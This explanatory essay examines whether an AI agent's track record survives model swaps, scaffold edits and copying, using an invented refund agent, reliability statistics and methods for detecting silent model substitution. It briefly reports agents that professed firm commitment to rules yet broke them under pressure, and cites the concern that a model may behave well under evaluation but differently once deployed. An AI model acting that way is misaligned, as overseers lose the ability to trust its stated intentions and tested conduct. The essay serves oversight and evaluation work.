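# Whether an AI agent's track record carries over to new versions, copies and scaffolds

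## What a track record tells us about a person and about an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. For example, it might read a customer's message, look up an order, choose a response and carry it out. Organisations tend to start agents with few permissions, meaning actions they may take without a person's prior approval, and grant more as good results accumulate. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for engineers, recommends that sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, trigger human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

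Agents change often, sometimes without notice. An agent's track record, the log of its past tasks and their outcomes, comes from one particular combination of model and software. When the vendor replaces the model, an engineer adds a tool, or the company starts a thousand copies, someone has to decide how much of the old record carries over to what is now running. They also have to decide whether to reset the agent, which means withdrawing its permissions until it has built up evidence of its own.

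People already trust agents that change while they use them. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent Claude Code, new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom. The article lists users' growing trust and the product's steady improvement among the likely reasons for the agent's growing autonomy. So part of what experienced users learned was about earlier versions of the agent.

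### How professions widen authority

In medicine, supervisors hand over responsibility to trainees in steps. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, a conceptual paper on health care training, gives the example of a physician whose senior student is about to take a history from a 29-year-old with a cough. The physician must decide whether to sit in the room or just hear the student's summary afterwards, and the decision may change if the patient is 49 and also has chest pain. Formal schemes divide a profession's work into "entrustable professional activities", which a supervisor can hand over one at a time. The decision to hand them over depends on more than skill. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, on the training of medical physicists, includes whether the trainee reports results honestly, admits mistakes and knows when to seek help.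 *Beyond the Numbers*, a study of internship training, adds factors that have little to do with the trainee, such as the supervisor's own readiness to trust.

Relying on a person's track record assumes that the person who did good work in March is the same person who turns up in April. This assumption usually goes unstated because it nearly always holds for people. A person's name stays attached to the same knowledge, habits and character, which mostly change slowly enough for colleagues to notice.

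People's reliability varies too, though. A surgeon is less reliable at the end of a night shift than at nine in the morning. Skills fade, eyesight declines, and a good accountant makes beginner's mistakes at a new firm. A frozen model, one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) nobody alters, doesn't change in these ways, so in this one respect it is a better subject for a track record than any employee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. The same weights can still produce different answers to the same request, since most systems choose words partly at random, but the probabilities behind those answers stay the same.

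This difference matters when someone applies a rule from personnel management to AI agents. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) starts from the analogy with a new employee. It is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Sato objects that an agent with 200 successful sessions holds the same credentials as one deployed yesterday, and proposes scores that rise with good conduct and fall back towards a starting value while the agent is idle. A person who has not done a job for six months may well have got worse at it, but a model's weights do not change in storage. The refund policy, the customers, or the model that the vendor serves under the old name may have changed in that time, and an operator can check for those changes directly rather than infer them from idle time. Lowering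 scores for idleness also fails to account for an agent that works every day and is given a new model.

### The parts that can change under one name

OpenAI divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions. Slightly finer distinctions help in deciding whether a track record carries over. The model is the trained network, defined by its weights, and a version is one set of weights released under a name or date. The scaffold is everything around the model: instructions, tools, memory, safeguards and the program that runs the agent.

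Most companies rent a model over the internet and request it by name, but the name may not determine which weights they get. Google's changelog for its Gemini developer service has examples. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it deprecated that model and began routing every request for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a customer's program could keep requesting 3.7 and get answers from 3.8. Google also offers some names that it intends to reassign to different models over time. It switched "gemini-flash-latest" to one model in January 2026 and to another in May. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before such a switch, and recommends that most finished products use a stable name instead. Its documentation says that the models behind stable names "usually don't change".

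Other vendors have different rules. Anthropic's newer undated model names refer to fixed snapshots, although Anthropic says people commonly think they move to newer models. Its older short names do point to the most recent dated snapshot. Microsoft, which rents out OpenAI's models among others, lets the customer choose. A deployment set to upgrade automatically moves to the new default version, and Microsoft warns that customers may notice changes in behaviour. A deployment that opts out keeps its version until Microsoft retires the model, after which requests return errors. A company that rents its model can therefore freeze it only temporarily, and whether it is frozen today may depend on a setting that somebody picked at installation without much thought.

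The company can also alter the weights itself by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. It might use the retailer's past cases to teach the model the house style. The agent's public name and tools would stay the same.

Changing the scaffold is even easier. OpenAI's guide suggests writing one general set of instructions with blanks for policy details, so that teams only have to change a value when circumstances change. This is sensible, and it means a one-word edit can change which customers get refunds. The guide also advises teams to build a first version with the most capable model and then try smaller ones to save money, so they may plan from the start to change the model. Tools change too. When Google replaced its general-purpose Antigravity agent in September 2026, the new version edited files by replacing ranges of lines, whereas the old one had rewritten the whole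 file. Google gave the new version a new name, but it told customers who read only the agent's final output to update the name "and nothing else changes", which was true of their code but not of how the agent worked.

Unlike the agent's other parts, its memory can change without anyone deciding to change it. If the agent stores notes on past cases and reads them later, its own work will have changed it by the 4,000th refund.

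Finally, a company can run many copies of the same model and scaffold at once, which has no parallel among human professionals. A hospital that comes to trust a resident cannot have that resident work on forty wards at the same time.

### What 4,600 clean refunds prove

The calculations below use an invented example. A retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the complaint, checks the order and proposes to pay or refuse, and a clerk reviews each proposal before the retailer pays anything. A serious error is paying someone who isn't owed a refund or refusing someone who is. The clerk has found no serious error in 4,600 refunds, and the head of customer service wants to let the agent pay without review.

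Let p be the agent's failure rate, the probability of a serious error on a refund drawn from its normal work. One refund goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent refunds all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a clean run would have to be. The 99% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 1% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.01

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −4.6. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

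p ≈ 4.6/n

For 95% confidence, 0.05 replaces 0.01. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is 3/n. With n = 4,600, the retailer can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, or 95% confident that it is below about 0.065%.

Medical researchers call the 95% version of this calculation the rule of three, and use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has shown. It was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Engineers have used the 99% version to test software. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a utility that offered its regulator a statistical test of the program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To show with 99%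 confidence that the program failed at most once per thousand demands, the test needed exactly 4,603 demands without a failure. A single failure during the test would have raised the total to 6,636, even if nobody tried to fix the fault.

A bound of 0.1% is an upper limit on the agent's rate of serious errors, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be far lower or only a little lower. An agent that makes a serious error once in 2,000 refunds, for example, would still get through 4,600 of them cleanly about one time in ten. Littlewood and Wright call it "dangerously misleading" to treat the bound as the true rate, because the remaining 1% of doubt covers everything from slightly worse than the target to hopeless.

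In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that after a period of failure-free operation, an observer with no prior opinion should expect a 50:50 chance of another failure-free period of the same length. Their formula for the chance of surviving a further period t after a clean period t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). Counting refunds instead of hours, the retailer has even odds of another 4,600 clean refunds and about one chance in eleven of another 46,000.

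By this arithmetic, a student who takes fifty histories without a serious slip has shown only that their failure rate is probably below 6%. Supervisors can still reasonably trust the student, because they start with strong beliefs about people who have got through medical school and use the fifty histories only to adjust those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini conclude more generally that confidence in very high reliability has to come mostly from prior belief, and that this belief needs a scientific foundation. A retailer with a new kind of agent has much less basis for prior belief, so it has to rely more on the agent's record.

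### What the bound assumes

The formula holds only if the refunds are independent and neither the agent nor the task mix (the kinds of refund and how often each occurs) changes. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, insists that assessors take such conditions literally, and adds that they must have detected every failure. If the clerk notices only half of the serious errors, for example, the 99% bound doubles to 0.2%.

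Independence means that the result of one refund does not change the odds on another. Ladkin finds this plausible for software that returns to the same starting state after each use, but an agent with a memory does not return to the same state. Even if the agent has no memory, similar refunds come in groups. A faulty kettle might produce ten near-identical complaints, which the agent handles all correctly or all incorrectly. If the whole record consists of such groups, the retailer has 460 separate tests instead of 4,600, and the bound rises to 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a clean run justifies less confidence even when the assessor merely doubts independence. In one of the paper's examples, lengthening the clean run eventually reduces confidence, presumably because the run begins to look like one test repeated many times. This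 does not happen if the assessor allows that the software may have no faults.

The calculation assumes that the agent never changed, because it uses a single failure rate, p, for every refund. If the retailer had switched models after refund 3,000, the present agent would have only 1,600 clean refunds, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.29%. This applies even if the switch was meant as an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make things.

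On the task mix, Ladkin gives the example of critical software with a hidden maintenance mode. A rare combination of inputs switches on this mode, which stops the software from doing its normal job. A client whose inputs match the old pattern except for that one combination could still see regular failures. For the refund agent, the rare combination might be a gift card used on an order shipped abroad.

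The retailer collected the evidence while a clerk checked every payment, and wants to use it to justify having no clerk. Better record-keeping will not fix this mismatch. If the 4,600 refunds were mostly small and the new permission covers large ones, granting it changes the task mix. Fraudsters may also try harder once they learn that no person is checking. So even if nobody has changed the model, the retailer is making a decision about new conditions with a bound that describes the agent under the old ones.

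Now suppose that, on the evening after refund 4,600, the vendor routes the old name to a new model while the retailer prepares to start the holiday season with a thousand copies. Whether the 0.1% still means anything depends on three questions. Does the record belong to the weights, the whole agent, or something else? Which changes should reset it? And what do many copies change, given that they can add evidence quickly but may all make the same mistake?

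## Deciding what the record belongs to

The retailer's log lists 4,600 refunds under one agent's name. A name is a weak basis for a track record, because an operator can keep the name and replace the whole agent. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, distinguish an agent's container from its configuration. The container is the name, account or address others use to find the agent. The configuration is the model, instructions, tools and memory that determine what it does. They argue that existing schemes for identifying agents verify the container but not the configuration. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most of the identities in one public registry were placeholders with no working agent behind them.

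The retailer could attach its log to something more definite: the model's weights, the whole configured agent, a persistent agent defined by its memory and identity files, or the company that answers for the agent's work. The choice affects whether the log still applies after the vendor switches models.

### The case for each candidate

The agent uses its weights to make every decision, such as whether to pay or refuse, whatever its instructions and memory contain. The weights also stay the same until somebody changes them. A record that belonged to the weights would be useful to many people, since Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most AI agents relied on three model families, so many products share a model and differ only in configuration. But configuration matters a great deal, and they also cite an experiment in which giving a model a persona made its output up to six times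 as toxic without changing the weights.

That is a reason to attach the record to the whole configured agent. The weights, instructions, tools, memory and controlling program produced the record together, and an operator who swaps any one of them may get different behaviour. Hu and colleagues propose "configuration binding", a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its exact configuration. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. This is the most cautious of the four options. Taken literally, it leaves an agent with a memory almost no record, because each refund adds a note to the memory and so resets the agent's reputation. Hu and colleagues concede that they have not solved how fine-grained the binding should be.

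A persistent agent is closer to what users mean by "my assistant". The assistant knows their preferences, remembers a promise from last month and picks up unfinished work, and they still treat it as the same assistant after its model changes.

Finally, the record could belong to whoever has to answer for the agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action of an AI system to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals so that the law could penalize the systems themselves. Thin identity is enough for a customer whom the agent wrongly refused a refund, because the retailer owes the money whichever weights were running. Arbel and colleagues point out that an ordinary corporation persists even if every part of it is replaced, and that courts can hold it responsible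 without knowing which employee did wrong.

### How a persistent agent survives a change of model

In September 2026 Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, worked out the idea of a persistent agent in detail. They ask what must remain continuous for two runs at different times to be runs of the same agent, and answer with three components:

P = (I, M, B)

I is the identity record, which holds the agent's name, relationships and values. M is its durable memory, including unfinished work. B is its "body", the version-controlled code, prompts, tools, policies and tests. The replaceable parts are the model, the program that calls it, the host computer and the chat accounts people use to reach the agent. Most of the scaffold therefore counts as part of the agent, but the model does not.

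The three components may change over time, as long as the changes have a traceable history. When an operator only moves the agent to a new model or machine, the identity version and the body revision must stay the same. The memory may grow, but the new memory must continue the old one. Zhao and Zhao turn this into six rules, which they call continuity invariants:

- **Identity:** the agent keeps its identity record and lineage unless someone with authority changes them.
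- **Memory:** memory and unfinished work carry on from their recorded history, and nobody silently resets them.
- **Body:** the new host runs the same revision of the software unless someone separately approves another.
- **Authority:** at most one cooperating run may act as the agent at any time.
- **Capability:** operators can see any ability that the agent gains or loses in the move, and do not mistake it for a change of identity.
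- **Self-description:** the name of the model, host or chat account does not overwrite the agent's own name.

To carry out a move, the operator stops the old run and blocks it from acting. The operator then saves and validates a checkpoint, connects the new model and accounts, and loads the saved state. The new run receives authority only after it passes a final check. Each handover raises a counter, and the software rejects any work that arrives under an old number.

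This lets Zhao and Zhao separate operations that people tend to lump together. Migration replaces the model, host or chat account and continues the same agent, as when the retailer moves its refund agent to another vendor's model. Replication starts the same checkpoint in two places at once, for example to run a second copy for the holiday season. Both runs share a history, but neither is the sole continuation unless someone coordinates them. Descent, or forking, creates a new agent with its own identity, private memory and governance, such as a copy given to a foreign subsidiary to manage as its own. After replication or descent, the copies may hold identical memories and give identical answers about who they are, so Zhao and Zhao use authority to settle which one is the successor, because copying does not confer it.

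The researchers tested the design on working agents. One agent with an established memory moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, then from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory, software revision and 22 past task numbers survived. In a separate supervised series, five agents each began a small arithmetic task under Codex, finished it under another system called Muse, and returned. All five succeeded at the first attempt, as did five controls that did not move. In a further run, the researchers killed the Muse process before it replied. The task resumed from its checkpoint and finished once, and the system rejected a late reply to the original request.

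These are good results for keeping files and authority in order, but they have little bearing on conduct. A task of adding and multiplying a few integers would not reveal whether the new model is more easily talked into giving a refund. Zhao and Zhao state that their results do not establish behavioural equivalence. They also want operators to preserve permissions during a move or revise them deliberately, and to authorise any gain in capability. So even on their account, the refund agent could remain the same agent after an overnight move and still have no right to pay refunds without review.

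### Three changes that divide the candidates

The candidates disagree most clearly when only part of the agent changes.

| The record belongs to | Model replaced, memory kept | Memory wiped, model kept | One agent copied into two that learn different things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Record ends | Record continues | Both copies keep it, and each adds to it |
| The whole configured agent | Record ends | Record ends | Both start with it and lose it as their memories diverge |
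| The persistent agent | Record continues | Record ends, unless someone authorised the change | The authorised successor keeps it |
| The company | Record continues | Record continues | The company keeps it and answers for both copies |

An agent's memory may work differently after its model is replaced. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, gave two small open models the same 48 invented histories, let each write its own memory of them, and then had each read the other's. When the memory stored facts in a fixed format, such as "Project A, deadline, Friday", the swap changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. When the models wrote free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 points in one direction of the swap and fell by 13.3 in the other. Most of the shortfall in the notes came from facts left out by the model that wrote them. Rewriting the notes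 without the original history never restored performance to 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. Rewriting them with the original history did so in 34 of 48 cases for one direction of the swap. A retailer that plans to keep its agent's memory when it changes models should therefore keep the raw case files too.

The effect of wiping the memory depends on how much the agent relied on it. If its notes contain only remarks like "customer was polite", losing them won't affect its refund decisions. But if the agent used its notes to keep track of which courier's tracking pages are unreliable, it may start refusing refunds to people who are owed money once the notes are gone.

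When an agent is copied, the persistent-agent answer seems a poor guide to how each copy will behave. On the day of the split, the record of 4,600 refunds applies equally well to both copies. Suppose one copy then handles electronics and the other clothing, and the electronics copy writes itself a note that a broken seal usually means fraud. Its later errors may come from that note, which the clothing copy has never read. Giving one copy the authority to continue as "the" refund agent doesn't change how either will treat the next customer. Assigning the record to the weights is also incomplete, because the two copies can make different errors with the same weights.

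### Measuring whether conduct survives

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested the common assumption that an agent will behave as before if its operator loads the same files onto a new model. They describe an agent as

A = (M, Σ, P)

where M is the model, Σ is the state that the operator supplies (a persona, memories and standing rules) and P is the task and the format of the interaction. In a model transition, M changes while Σ and P stay the same. The same model can vary from one session to the next, so Kang and colleagues first ran each model twice with identical files. They count a change as "identity drift" only if it exceeds this reload variation.

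They also distinguish three levels of verification. At the lowest, the agent reports on itself. At the next, a separate model judges what the agent did. At the highest, a fixed program compares the decision with a known correct answer. The experiment used a separate model as judge and gave it the list of correct choices.

The test cases were 96 workplace dilemmas from 12 regulated fields, in which an agent must choose between following a rule and bending it. Before each case, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then presented the case, recorded the agent's choice, pushed back, and recorded whether it held firm. The supplied files described an assistant for whom rules are non-negotiable, and included three memories of resisting pressure. In 5,760 runs, the researchers tested three open models on all 96 cases five times under each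 of four conditions: with the files, with the files again in a fresh session, without them, and with an added note to the agent that its backend had changed but its identity had not.

| Model | Followed the rule after pressure, with the files | Effect of the files, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +1.2 |
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1% | +5.8 |

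Swapping GLM and Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 points, and swapping Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. Both changes exceeded the reload variation, but the 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek did not. The added note about an unchanged identity made no significant difference to any model.

Asking the agents about their intentions revealed none of this. In every run, the judge rated the agent's advance commitment to the rules as strong or absolute. After pressure, the agents still broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs with the standard files, depending on the model. An operator who relied on those assurances would have concluded that every transition had preserved the agent.

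The condition without files in effect wipes the memory and persona while keeping the model, so it can be compared with the swaps. For GLM and DeepSeek, removing the files had no significant effect, which fits the view that the record belongs to the weights. For Gemma, removing them lowered the score by 5.8 points, a larger drop than replacing Gemma with either of the other models while keeping the files. The part of the agent that mattered most differed between models, and no general rule about weights or memory would have predicted this.

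Kang and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the GLM–DeepSeek pairing as preserving identity. The 95% confidence interval for that pair runs from −1.8 to +3.5 points, which includes a drift as large as the one they detected between GLM and Gemma. The evidence of drift between Gemma and DeepSeek is also weak, since the interval starts at 0.1 and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Two models with equal average scores may also fail on different cases.

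The retailer would also need a much larger test to confirm that a bound of 0.1% still holds. Each model had 480 runs per condition, which can reveal a new model that is much worse under pressure. But even if those runs were independent, an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would probably have no failures in 480, and one that fails three times as often would have none about a quarter of the time.

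### What identity benchmarks measure

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, tried to measure an agent's identity directly with five scores. Identifiability is whether the agent gives the same name and role each time it starts, continuity is whether it remembers earlier parts of a session, and consistency is whether it gives matching answers to reworded questions. Persistence is whether it keeps the same account of itself and its goals across sessions, and recovery is how well it returns to its original state after someone has misled it. The scores themselves are outdated because they tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, but the relation between identity and performance is more interesting. Identifiability was zero in all five experiments, yet the agents often planned well when they had suitable tools. In one experiment, persistence was perfect with and without retrieved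 memories, but the agents planned worse with the memories.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, distinguish recalling facts about oneself, combining them into a description, and acting on them in a new situation. They installed 16 invented identities on three models. The agents named their "parent", the identity they descended from, in all 48 cases when asked directly, but in only one when asked to describe themselves, including where they came from. In a follow-up with eight identities, explicitly asking for the name, parent and form of address raised the number of descriptions that included all three from none to seven.

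The scores also depend on the grader. When two models from different vendors graded the same answers, the average scores they gave differed by 12.5 percentage points. All the agents in the main study were fresh installations, so the benchmark has not yet measured the same agent before and after a change of model.

In their later paper *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) compute persistence from logs of the scaffold's state, to separate "talking like a stable self from being organized like one". This is better than asking the agent. But a refund agent could have a stable name, lineage and internal organisation and still pay the wrong people. Of all these measures, the questions about acting on one's values in a new situation come closest to what the retailer needs, but they would have to be about refunds.

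### Accountability and prediction

Hu and colleagues observe that reputation informs others about how someone is likely to behave and also disciplines that person, who loses business after behaving badly. One record can serve both purposes for a human being, because the person who would suffer the penalty is also the cause of the conduct. With an AI agent, the penalty can fall on someone or something other than the cause of the conduct.

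Accountability depends on continuity of identity. If a customer complains in June about a refusal in March, someone has to find the case, establish what the agent had promised, and pay. The retailer's legal identity determines who pays, and the agent's preserved files show what it did and under whose authority. Replacing the model in April changes neither. Responsibility can also extend beyond one party. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that, after an agent causes harm, its supervising agents might face weaker sanctions, later agents of the same lineage might face closer scrutiny, and the organisation might lose reputation. Accountability fails if a party can escape a bad record by easily taking a new identity, a problem that *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses.

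A track record helps predict an agent's conduct to the extent that whatever caused the earlier conduct is still in place. Those causes always include the weights, and they include the instructions, tools and notes to the extent that these affect decisions. This is why removing the same files made a difference for Gemma but no detectable difference for GLM. A statement about identity can also be a cause. One of the main claims of *The Artificial Self* is that self-models cause behaviour, and Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's idea of what it was affected its behaviour as much as changing its goals did.

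Accountability usually requires a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the retailer owes the refund. Arbel and colleagues note that philosophical theories of identity leave open how much an agent can change and still be the same agent. Prediction doesn't require settling that question, because evidence can carry over in part. More of it should carry over when a change affects fewer of the causes of the agent's behavior. The retailer should therefore store the model version, instructions, tool versions and state of the memory with each refund, so that it can work out which of the 4,600 refunds came from an agent similar to the one it is running.

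Hu and colleagues would object to giving the record even this much weight. They consider reputation structurally inapplicable to AI agents, partly because an agent does not suffer when its rating falls. This is a serious objection to using reputation to discipline agents, but a much weaker one to using it to predict their behavior. Penalties could not deter the reactor program that Littlewood and Wright discuss either, yet thousands of demands handled without failure were still evidence about its reliability, provided nobody altered it. Hu and colleagues themselves recommend configuration binding, which would let a reputation stand until the configuration changes. That would have little point if records never predicted anything. Their argument is strongest for open markets, where a buyer cannot see what system is operating under a name. The retailer can see much more because it writes the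 agent's instructions and chooses its tools.

They also warn that a model may behave well under evaluation and differently once deployed. This applies to the retailer too. If the clerk's review was one of the causes of the agent's good conduct, that conduct may not continue without the review, even if every cause inside the agent stays the same.

### Whether a developer can earn trust across versions

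All this may seem too strict on new models, since a retailer could trust a new model partly because of its developer, just as a supervisor can trust a new student partly because of the medical school. The same company trained both versions, studied the old one's failures, tried to repair them and tested the result. Those practices continue from version to version and help to cause the next version's behaviour.

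The developer's record should count too, but on different evidence. The 4,600 refunds come from one version, so they are close to a single observation of how well the developer's practices work. To judge those practices, the retailer has to count releases. Suppose a developer has issued 20 updates and none has caused a serious regression, meaning that the new version gets important tasks wrong that the old one did correctly. The 95% upper bound on the chance of such a regression is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, so as many as one release in seven could still be a bad one. Few developers will have released 20 comparable versions while their staff, training methods and tests stayed much the same, and two models from one developer can differ considerably in conduct.

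The developer's tests may also have little to do with refunds, and the retailer's own practices are better evidence on that point. The retailer might replay old cases on each new model before switching, have a clerk review the first few hundred decisions, and keep the previous version available for as long as the vendor allows. If those checks have repeatedly caught bad changes before customers noticed, the retailer has grounds to expect them to catch the next one. Confidence that somebody will find and limit errors quickly can justify a faster trial of a new model, even when nobody yet knows its failure rate.

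A company's good reputation also gives it a reason to maintain its practices. Hu and colleagues trace corporate reputation back to people who can lose money, jobs or their liberty, something they find missing in an AI agent. This incentive affects how hard the developer will try, but the developer's record gives only a starting estimate of how well the new version will handle refunds. That estimate can serve as the prior belief that Littlewood and Strigini call for, but the retailer still has to update it with results from the version it is about to use.

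## Checking that the agent now running is the one that earned the record

To judge how much of the record still applies, the retailer has to find out what has changed since the agent earned it. This is easy for the files on its own computers but not for a model it rents.

### What to store with each refund

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, written for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends keeping a complete history of changes to an agent's instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries, with test results linked to each version. It warns that changing an agent's instructions can be risky even when no code changes. It also recommends marking one version as known to be good to roll back to, since the previous version may have gone live only an hour earlier.

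A log used for decisions about trust should record more than the model version, instructions, tool versions and state of the memory. The entry for refund 2,317 should also include the company that hosts the model, any fine-tuning, the safeguards, and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. The customer's case, the agent's proposal and the clerk's verdict should be in the entry too.

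The list should include any agent software that the retailer gets from a vendor. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a run of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, one of them a kit that other companies use to build agents. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the model's weights had not changed, and each of the three changes reached different users at different times. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's explanation of one change. The company meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, which made the agent seem forgetful. A refund agent built on that kit could have got worse while its model, instructions and tools stayed the same, and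 only a change in the kit's version number would have shown why.

### What a fingerprint proves

The retailer can make a single fingerprint for all these items with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The retailer hashes each file, lists the results, and hashes the list. The final string is the fingerprint, which the retailer logs with every refund. Two refunds with the same fingerprint came from the same set of files. The retailer should hash the memory separately, so that a new note does not change the fingerprint.

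A hash does not show how much has changed. A corrected spelling mistake and a rewritten refund policy both produce a new hash, so the retailer has to keep the files as well. The hash also does not prove that the agent used those files, unless the program that starts the agent computes the hash as it loads them. Anyone who controls the log can also replace an old entry together with its hash. To make this harder, each entry can include the hash of the one before it, so that altering refund 900 would change every later hash. If the retailer sends the latest hash to its auditor once a week, the auditor can detect any later change to the entries before it.

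None of these checks work on a rented model. The retailer can hash the weights of a model it runs itself, but if the vendor runs the model, the retailer can hash only the model's name.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, discuss a way to check which model is running even when its weights are secret. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can report which code and weights it has loaded. A developer could publish a hash of its secret weights, and customers could compare it with the processor's report. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, it produced about 3% less text per second than without the sealed area. Customers would have to trust the chip maker instead of the vendor, and the vendor would still have to agree to provide the reports.

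### What pinning a version guarantees

Most customers rely on pinning, which means requesting a dated version instead of a name that the vendor switches to newer models. Pinning protects them from routine upgrades. But the vendor is in effect promising only to keep the same weights, and those weights can give different answers when the vendor runs them differently.

In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic was serving its models on three hardware platforms. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A log that recorded only the model's name would not have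 shown any change during those weeks.

A vendor can also redirect a versioned name to another model, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Chauvin and colleagues found that on 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a model with twice as many parameters. Together AI listed the change publicly.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

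Asking a model the same question a month apart and comparing the answers is not a reliable way to tell whether the model has changed, even with the randomness turned off. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services hosting two open models, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Small differences in hardware and software can change a word, and every later word may then change too.

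Researchers therefore compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that the retailer could use as follows:

1. While the agent is earning its record, send the model 25 prompts ten times each and save the 250 answers.
2. Later, send the same prompts with the same settings and save another 250.
3. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character. Average this similarity among the old answers, among the new answers, and between old and new.
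4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. If the model is the same, the result should be close to zero.
5. Shuffle the labels "old" and "new" at random many times and recalculate. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that something has changed.

If the retailer skipped the first step and saved no answers in the spring, it can't use this test in the autumn to check whether it is still running the same model.

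Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by watermarking the text or by quantization, which saves money by storing the weights with fewer digits. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, though it was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. When they replaced one model with another, it caught every swap except some within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per test, and found that 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights.

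Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by choosing more sensitive prompts. They search for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. Even at the lowest randomness setting, the model still alternates between the two, but a tiny change in the weights can make it always produce the same one. They sample five such prompts 50 times each at the start, then three times each at every later check. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for an average service in their sample. Over 23 days of daily checks, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. The method relies on the first word the model produces, so it fails when the vendor hides the model's reasoning. They also found no suitable prompts for about a fifth of the services they searched.

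### When only some requests go to another model

A vendor could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantized model supplied 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance.

Sending even a small fraction of requests to a different model could matter to the retailer. Suppose the vendor sends one request in ten to a model that makes a serious error on 1% of refunds. Those requests alone would contribute 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, as much as the 99% confidence upper bound that the retailer had established from 4,600 clean refunds.

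*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed for this case. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to measure how surprising each of 200 answers would be if that model had written it. Honest hosts choose different temperatures and other settings, which tend to make a whole batch of answers more or less surprising, so the auditor first adjusts for that shift. The auditor then counts the answers that are still extremely surprising, and raises the alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce. A test costs less than 16 cents in fees. This table gives the detection rates when another model secretly answered 10% of requests for Qwen3.8-27B:

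| Model that replaced it | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model of the same generation | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

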